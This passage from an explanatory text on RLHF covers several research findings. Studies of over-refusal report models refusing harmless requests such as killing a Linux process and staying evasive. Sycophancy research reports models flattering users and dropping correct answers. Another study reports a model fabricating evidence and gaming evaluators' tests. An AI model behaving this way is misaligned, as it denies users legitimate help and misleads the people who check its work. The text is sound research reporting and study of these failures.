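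Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers two tasks. In one, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful reply, which counted as the worse one in training. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming, and a single reward model could learn from both.

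For Llama 2, Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Training used the safety score if the prompt was likely to provoke a harmful answer or if that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A very helpful answer therefore couldn't make up for a very low safety score.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, mention two further designs. Safe RLHF treats harm as a cost c with a limit C. The policy should maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below C. In practice, training maximises

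E[r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)]

and raises λ whenever the average cost is over the limit. OpenAI's rule-based rewards break a written policy into clauses that a language model can check one by one, such as whether a refusal contains judgemental language. The results go into the reward. If the policy changes, the developer can edit a clause instead of collecting new comparisons.

### Why evasive answers scored well

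Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on red-teaming comparisons, and vice versa. A model that had learned nothing relevant would get about half of them right, so a score below that means the two sets of preferences conflict. For example, the reply that gives the most help to someone planning a robbery is the one that red-teamers marked as worse.

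Mixing the two kinds of data largely solved this for big reward models. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The conflict still appears in recent work. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. The one trained on harmlessness did best overall on the harmlessness tests, but the one trained on helpfulness did better than it on those where the right response was to answer.

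Many of the early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a red-teaming prompt. To give that answer, the policy only has to recognise harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful.

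Their data collection method made this worse. Because red-teamers always picked the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from there, the later turns contained almost no examples of handling a harmful request well. The reward model therefore learned little beyond what to avoid. The researchers had hoped for what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. A follow-up from Anthropic, *Constitutional AI* (2022), attributes the problem to crowdworkers rewarding evasiveness. It adds that the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after a single objectionable query.

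So some of the tension came from how the data was collected, not from the two goals themselves. Bai and colleagues partly fixed it by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They advised others to have workers choose the best reply to a harmful request, but in early trials, workers who were trying to provoke harmful replies found it confusing to pick the least harmful one and often made mistakes.

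### Killing a Linux process

The best-known over-refusals date from 2023. Lambert reproduces two of them in *Over Optimization*. When asked how to kill a Linux process, Llama 2's chat model declined to explain how to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". It then suggested some tools for investigating the process, including `kill`, the command the user needed. Claude 2.1 apologised when asked how to kill all the Python processes on a server, and said it shouldn't give recommendations about harming them.

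Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest that year to measure such mistakes. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "kill" in a question about killing a computer process. Others use a figure of speech, ask about violence in a video game, or ask for the definition of something unpleasant. The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts that look similar, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. Without those instructions, it fully refused 14%.

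XSTest uses handwritten prompts, while OR-Bench, from 2024, uses language models to generate them. One model writes harmful requests and rewrites them into harmless ones that still look suspicious, and other models check the results. OR-Bench has 80,000 of these prompts in ten categories, including a harder subset of about 1,000, and a separate set of 600 toxic prompts. The tested models that refused more of the toxic prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

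Counting refusals isn't straightforward either. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of refusal openings. The probability of each opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This measure needs no judge and can detect a tendency to refuse even when the sampled answer complies. But the list includes "No," and "It is not recommended to", which could also begin a good answer to a medical question.

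*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a model to grade responses from 1 to 5. A 1 is a direct answer, a 2 is a partial answer or a refusal with a useful alternative, and a 5 is a refusal that blocks even safe, related requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation. A yes-or-no count of refusals can miss a shift from 5s to 2s, which users would surely notice.

### Rates in 2026

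Developers now report very low rates of needless refusal on their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers sensitive but harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages.

| Model | Over-refusal through the programming interface, no system prompt | Over-refusal on claude.ai, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
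| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Fable 5.1 has the lowest rates of needless refusal, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. On cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, a programming tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also needlessly refused others more often.

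Such rates depend heavily on who picks the prompts. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on that model's release, reports an over-refusal rate of 0.23% in Anthropic's tests. On RefusalBench, a public leaderboard, the same model refused 33% of the prompts classed as benign, while Grok 4.20 refused 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4%. The more than hundredfold gap between Opus 4.5's two rates can't be noise, so the two sets of prompts must differ greatly in how suspicious they look, or in what their makers consider benign.

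RefusalBench also has dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and how often a model should refuse these is even more a matter of policy. Opus 4.5 refused all of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17%. A higher refusal rate on these prompts counts as better on the leaderboard, but a developer who wants the model to give a safe partial answer would disagree.

Models that take spoken input seem to be much further behind. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested audio models on recorded requests that only seemed harmful, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Every model's average over-refusal rate fell when the researchers added a written description of the background, so the models had apparently made poor use of the context in the recording.

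Some requests are blocked by classifiers that are separate from the trained policy. Fable 5 came with such classifiers for areas including biology and cybersecurity, and when one was triggered, an older model could answer instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing company, saw this happen on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, met refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. Users can't easily tell whether a classifier or the policy blocked their request, but developers need to know, because changing the preference data won't fix a classifier.

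Filters make the same two errors as policies: they miss harmful prompts and flag harmless ones. Bai and colleagues tested a filter that scored each prompt by how far its hidden state lay from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. Given one harmful and one helpful prompt, it scored the harmful one higher about 85% of the time, without having seen any harmful examples. Ten harmful examples raised that to 94%. But such a filter detects unusual prompts, many of which are harmless.

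### Weighing two error rates

According to Anthropic's figures for messages about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt responded unsuitably to 0.70% of the risky messages and refused none of the benign ones. On claude.ai, with the system prompt, it responded unsuitably to none of the risky messages and refused 0.45% of the benign ones.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages on the subject and 1% of them are risky. Without the system prompt, it gives unsuitable responses to 0.70% of the 1,000 risky messages, or 7. With the prompt it gives none, but it refuses 0.45% of the 99,000 harmless messages, or about 446. The system prompt is worth having if one unsuitable response is worse than about 64 needless refusals. If 10% of the messages are risky, the prompt prevents 70 unsuitable responses and causes 405 needless refusals, so the threshold drops to about 6.

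In general, if q is the share of risky messages, the stricter setting is better when

harm of one unsuitable response / harm of one needless refusal > (1 − q)/q × (rise in over-refusal / fall in unsuitable responses).

Because of the factor (1 − q)/q, a tiny over-refusal rate can still affect many people, and a general chatbot and a crisis service might reasonably use different settings. These counts are rough. The 0.45% has a margin of error of 0.34 points, so the 446 could be anything from about 110 to 780. Test prompts are also harder than everyday ones, so real rates of both errors are probably lower.

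The calculation also leaves out longer conversations, where the system prompt helped far more. Fable 5.1 handled 60% of the longer conversations about self-harm appropriately without the system prompt and 94% with it. That difference is the main reason to use the system prompt for this subject.

### Whether RLHF is to blame

Lambert thinks developers' guidelines for the training data set the balance between safety and everything else in the models of 2023, and that system prompts shifted it further. He therefore thinks the popular complaint about these models, "too much RLHF", blamed the wrong thing. In *Lecture 9*, he adds that developers were going through an overly cautious period, and that safety was one of the few things they could steer well with RLHF. The complaint faded quickly once developers changed what they asked for, while RLHF remained in use.

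Several results support him. Removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's refusals on XSTest by more than half, with no change to its weights. Anthropic's refusal rates for the same model also differ between claude.ai and the API. Meta ran a more direct test while developing Llama 2, keeping the helpfulness data fixed and adding increasing amounts of safety data. False refusals on a set of borderline prompts rose from about 15% to about 27%. On ordinary prompts they stayed below 0.1%, so the problem would not have shown up in an average over normal traffic.

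In a 2024 study, Connor Kissane and colleagues found that base models refused about half of harmful requests, compared with about nine in ten for the versions trained to chat. Base models may have learned to refuse from ordinary text, in which people turn down requests, and from recent web text, in which chatbots do. Post-training would then be strengthening an existing tendency. Refusal has also turned out to be shallow, leaving the model's knowledge intact, so a refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

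The algorithm also contributes, because optimisation exaggerates a mild preference for refusing just as it does one for length. If the reference model refuses a borderline request 10% of the time and refusing scores 1 point higher, the optimal policy refuses 23% of the time at β = 1 and 99.96% at β = 0.1. Bai and colleagues blamed over-optimisation for their evasive policies. It seems that the data and instructions determine whether refusals become more or less common, and the strength of optimisation determines by how much. "Too much RLHF" therefore explains only the size of the change.

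### Look-alike prompts in the data

If nearly every training prompt containing "kill" is harmful, the word alone is a very good predictor of whether labellers prefer a refusal. Suppose they prefer refusals on 990 of 1,000 such prompts. A reward model that uses only the word will learn to score refusals log(990/10), or 4.6 points, higher than answers. It will match the labellers' preference on 99% of these prompts, but it will also penalize any policy that explains how to kill a Linux process.

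The remedy is to add harmless prompts with the same wording and mark the helpful answer as preferred. With 980 of these, refusing and answering each win 990 times, and the best score gap from the word alone is zero. To predict the labels, the reward model now has to use the rest of the sentence. XSTest uses the same kind of paired prompts for testing rather than training. The added prompts have to cover many words and situations, though, because balancing "kill" doesn't prevent needless refusals of photography questions that contain "shoot".

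Developers can also change the reward on harmless prompts. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* averages two scores for these prompts, one from a Skywork reward model that encourages helpful answers and one from GPT-5-mini, which checks only whether the response is a refusal. This method requires knowing in advance which prompts are harmless, and for dual-use requests nobody can tell from the prompt alone.

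### Safe completions

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that a model shouldn't have to choose between answering such requests in full and refusing them. Their example is a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3, trained to refuse harmful requests, answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when slightly more suspicious wording asked for the same information. Its training had taught it to judge the user's apparent intent, which a user can disguise.

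Safe-completion training judges the response instead. In SFT, the examples demonstrate three options: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one model scores safety s from 0 to 1 and another scores helpfulness h from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h · s.

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer way to reach the user's goal. With scores made up for illustration, four responses to a dual-use question might compare like this:

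| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

In Bai and colleagues' setup, a bare refusal was an easy way to get a top score. The product removes that flaw, but it doesn't make safety an absolute limit. A response with a slight violation, at h = 1 and s = 0.8, would earn 0.8 and beat the overview, so the ranking depends heavily on how harshly the safety model scores borderline content.

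OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking instructions, and it is now whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model may now describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. It should still decline if a user states an intention to hurt someone, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

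The best-controlled evidence comes from two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but also differed from o3 in many other ways. Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
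|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

(Ties account for the rest of the helpfulness comparisons.) In the controlled pair, the share of responses rated plainly unsafe fell by a third.

Automatic grading of about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. The controlled model became safer on dual-use prompts and stayed about as safe on the others, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher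 one, and the training added just that kind of advice. The reviewers' preference is stronger evidence because they weren't using that scale.

A simple refusal rule does the most harm in biology, because blocking every risky-looking question also blocks students and researchers. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the controlled safe-completion model was as safe as its counterpart and about half a point more helpful. Graders rated the harm moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses to these prompts, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

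*ALTSTEER* (2026) combines the two approaches. It keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the content of the refusal towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

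## Agreement with the user and persuasive wrong answers

Sycophancy means endorsing or flattering the user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. Users complain about needless refusals, but many like being agreed with, so their feedback doesn't reliably discourage sycophancy and sometimes rewards it. In a related failure that is harder to catch, a model may learn to write wrong answers that convince the people checking them.

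### Three forms and how to test for them

A sycophantic model may endorse a false belief, give up a correct answer when the user objects, or praise work that doesn't deserve it. Agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy, because the user may be right. Researchers therefore test models with claims they know to be false, or compare responses to two requests that differ only in what the user seems to want to hear.

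In 2022 tests by Ethan Perez and colleagues, imaginary users introduced themselves as holding a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a multiple-choice question about it. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large pretrained models already agreed with the user's opinion, and RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. A 2023 rerun of one of the tests on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy, so the early evidence about base models was inconsistent.

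In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. All five showed every form of sycophancy tested, to some degree. They commented more favourably on an argument if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less favourably if the user claimed to dislike it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong suggestion from a user who was "really not sure" cut accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes. For example, one could name John Donne as the author of "Song" but still discussed it as Sylvia Plath's work when the user attributed it to her.

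### What people's choices reward

To find out whether human preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or empathetic. A regression then predicted people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and α is the weight of that feature. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although not always the best. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

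No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. A 56% preference corresponds to a score gap of only 0.24, but at β = 0.1 that gap would multiply the odds of an agreeing response by 11.

Optimisation had mixed results. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from Claude 2's training to pick the best of up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3. Choosing from more responses made the selected ones less likely to adopt users' wrong suggestions or repeat their misattributions. But Claude 2 repeated misattributions and gave biased feedback more often over the course of its own reinforcement learning. The same reward model can have opposite effects because the result also depends on the starting model's responses and the prompts.

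Some sycophancy was present before that reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or SFT must have contributed. But training with a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, and training with this one didn't. The reward model could apparently do better, because its best-of-n choices became less sycophantic when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored.

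"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested a preference model on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive response endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error to the persuasive response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the persuasive response 45% of the time. The persuasive responses were unusually strong, each chosen from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's conversation and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes came from being persuaded by the wrong answers, not from being flattered.

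*From Preference Data to Personalization* found that the preference for agreement varies between datasets. It measured this preference as how often the preferred response was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable.

| Claims made by users | Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | Arena votes | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
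| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user is right, which weakens the claim that people reward flattery. The Arena figure for invalid moral claims is a clear exception. Even when people sensibly prefer agreement with valid claims, their choices could cause problems, because a reward model trained mostly on such claims may learn to reward agreement in general.

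### Deferring to a claim and backing down

Yao and colleagues looked for the stage at which sycophancy appears. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished releases, on multiple-choice questions. Their method separates how firmly a model holds its answer from how far a suggestion moves it. The model's lead is

log p(its own answer) − log p(the suggested answer),

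and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the suggested answer 0.2, while another gives them 0.95 and 0.01. Measured in natural log probability, the model's own answer leads by 1.1 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. A suggestion that reduced both leads by 2 would make only the first model switch, although it affected both equally.

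Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, so finished models often switched less than their base models even though the user influenced them at least as much. A model that rarely switches can therefore still have a strong tendency to defer. A large lead also makes a model less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user is right.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the finished models ranked the sources in the same order as their base models in 196 of 200 cases. Part of the effect is priming, since a sentence that merely mentioned an option shifted the models toward it at least half as far as a professor's endorsement did.

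After the objection "Are you sure?", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained model dropped them more often than its base model did, even at equal certainty. When the user's reply named a wrong alternative, post-trained models adopted it in 61–100% of cases, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. For several of them, certainty made almost no difference.

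The habit of backing down had already appeared after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT model backed down most, and DPO reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. Preference training can evidently increase or reduce it, depending on how it is done.

The comparison with base models is a little uncertain. Base models are not trained to hold a conversation, so they may keep their answers partly because they do not treat the objection as an objection. Yao and colleagues excluded the OLMo 2 base model from this test because it stopped answering with a letter. They also measured only the answer letter, which may not reflect what a model would conclude after reasoning.

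### Predicting whether agreement will grow

Shapira and colleagues proved the covariance theorem for traits in general and then applied it to sycophancy. They took questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests in which the user makes a wrong guess or disputes the model's answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses by telling the model to support the user and 64 by telling it to be accurate. They scored all the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

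On roughly 30–40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than those that corrected the user. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. It was slightly higher when the user disputed an earlier answer than when the user suggested one. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so an average over all prompts could hide the problem.

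The two instructions may also have produced different styles of writing. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or tone, and reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, so some of the measured preference may be for confident or encouraging language.

They then divided the prompts by which kind of response had scored higher and ran best-of-n on a different model, a version of Llama 3 after SFT. As n increased, the selected responses agreed with the user's error more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. This is partly expected, because the same reward model measured the preference and selected the responses, but scores for one model's responses also predicted the direction of change for another's. A version of the Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT version, though this is only one pair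 of models.

The paper also shows which labeller biases produce a reward that favours agreement. Agreeing responses can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward, because the Bradley–Terry model scores responses in log-odds. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons, but their average score relative to corrections is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. Strong optimisation could still increase agreement, because most agreeing responses score above the corrections.

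Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. A labeler who shares a misconception in the prompt will tend to prefer the response that repeats it, and the person who wrote the prompt is especially likely to share it. This would be a reason to separate the two roles, as Schulman's question suggested, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture.

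### A minimal penalty

Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y),

where A is 1 if the response endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. For a single prompt, the right penalty is

λ = max{0, β · log(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the reference model's agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average among its other responses.

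If every agreeing response scores 1 and every correction scores 0, λ is 1, which cancels the difference. The formula also works when the average scores are equal. If half the agreeing responses score 0 and half score 2, while every correction scores 1, optimisation at β = 0.5 would raise agreement from 30% to 62%. A penalty of 0.66 would bring it back to 30%.

The researchers proved that this penalty yields the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the reference model does. It therefore changes the rest of what the model learned from RLHF as little as possible. But the penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so if the reference model is already sycophantic, as Yao and colleagues' results suggest it often will be, that sycophancy remains.

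The minimal penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know which prompts contain false beliefs. Without a way to identify those prompts, it would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right, much as Fein and colleagues' attempt to delete the agreement direction did. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a version with a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. They didn't train a policy with either version. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n, but nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits in practice.

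### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released model began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

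A small change in the weight of a reward signal can have a large effect on how often a model flatters. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1 point above. Raising the thumbs signal's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 then moves the flattering answer from 0.1 points behind to 0.1 points ahead. For a reference model that flatters 20% of the time, this raises the optimal policy's rate of flattery from 8% to 40% at β = 0.1.

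OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. However, the A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so they partly measured what the model had just been trained to obtain. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

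The rollout finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

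OpenAI's account is valuable because the company had access to the rewards and the test results. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The signal probably contributed to the problem, but how much is unknown.

Written instructions for AI judges can introduce the same bias. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but in one rubric Claude told the judge to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on each rubric and on a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the appealing values agreed inappropriately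 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values. At step 10, the gap had been 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

The same Meta study, from October 2026, also tested 14 existing models on 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement. It counted a response as inappropriate agreement if the response failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

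Sycophancy has therefore become rare in some models but persists in others. Several Claude models had some of the lowest rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newest models tested, agreed inappropriately 24.3% of the time, slightly more than the 21.4% average for the other 13. The study measured rates only once, so it can't show how fast they have fallen, and its figures can't be compared with those from 2023 because the tests differ. It also left out the latest models of late 2026 and switched off extended reasoning, which might change the results.

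Inappropriate agreement was most common where the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, averaging 34.2%, compared with 14.0% where the user seemed open to it. It was also more common for users' beliefs about themselves (29.8%) than for factual claims (16.6%). A test of only trivia questions would miss some of the worst cases.

Many assistants now store facts about their users and put them in front of each request. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had almost no effect on average. The user's profile added only 3.9 points when a long, unrelated technical conversation separated it from the message. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy in GPT-4o, although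 it had no evidence of a general effect. Developers should therefore test for sycophancy with memory switched on.

### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

A developer can test for sycophancy by changing what the user claims to believe. It's harder to notice that a model has become better at defending its mistakes, because the developer's own evaluators may accept those mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure this by having people judge answers that the researchers could check for correctness.

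One task was reading comprehension. A model based on Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task was programming. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge programs written by a model based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, and they could write and run their own tests.

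The researchers trained the models with PPO. For reading comprehension, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

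| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers people accepted | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgements, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgements, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

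True accuracy hardly improved. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was harder to inspect but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

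These experiments covered two tasks and small models, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. The programming reward also encouraged the model to pass simple tests without solving the problem. A more serious objection comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, in which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they fixed these bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

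The percentages in the table therefore shouldn't be treated as estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. In the ICLR Blogposts version, the critics say they don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers sometimes preferred persuasive falsehoods to corrections with explanations, which shows how that incentive can arise. How strongly it affects a sound RLHF run is still an open question.

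A developer can't answer that question from approval ratings. The share of answers that people accept is

accuracy × P(accept | right) + (1 − accuracy) × P(accept | wrong).

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and evaluators accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, or 64% of all its answers. If that overall rate later rises to 74%, accuracy may have improved to 85%, or it may have stayed at 60% while evaluators began to accept 65% of the wrong answers. To tell these apart, developers can mix in problems whose answers they already know and track how many wrong answers evaluators accept at each checkpoint. The reference answers have to come from a more reliable process than the evaluation. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, three to five people with no time limit had settled each reference answer.

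## Loss of variety and of calibrated confidence

RLHF makes a model's answers to the same request more alike, and it can leave the model more confident than its accuracy justifies. A reward model scores one response at a time, and a labeller usually sees only a few. Neither the scores nor the labeller's judgments reflect whether a thousand users who ask for a joke will all get the same one, so ordinary preference training does not directly reward variety.

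### Four equally good answers

Suppose a reference model answers a request for a joke with one of four equally good jokes, each 25% of the time. The optimal policy, derived earlier, multiplies each probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If all four jokes get the same score, the probabilities stay the same.

Suppose instead that the reward model scores the four jokes 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. These gaps are small: the model predicts that only 57% of labellers would choose the first joke over the last. At β = 0.1, the four factors are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the first joke's share rises to 64% and the last one's falls to 3%. At β = 0.05, the first joke's share is 86%.

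If these gaps were random errors, they would favour a familiar joke on one prompt and an odd one on the next. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that labellers have a consistent preference for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x),

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

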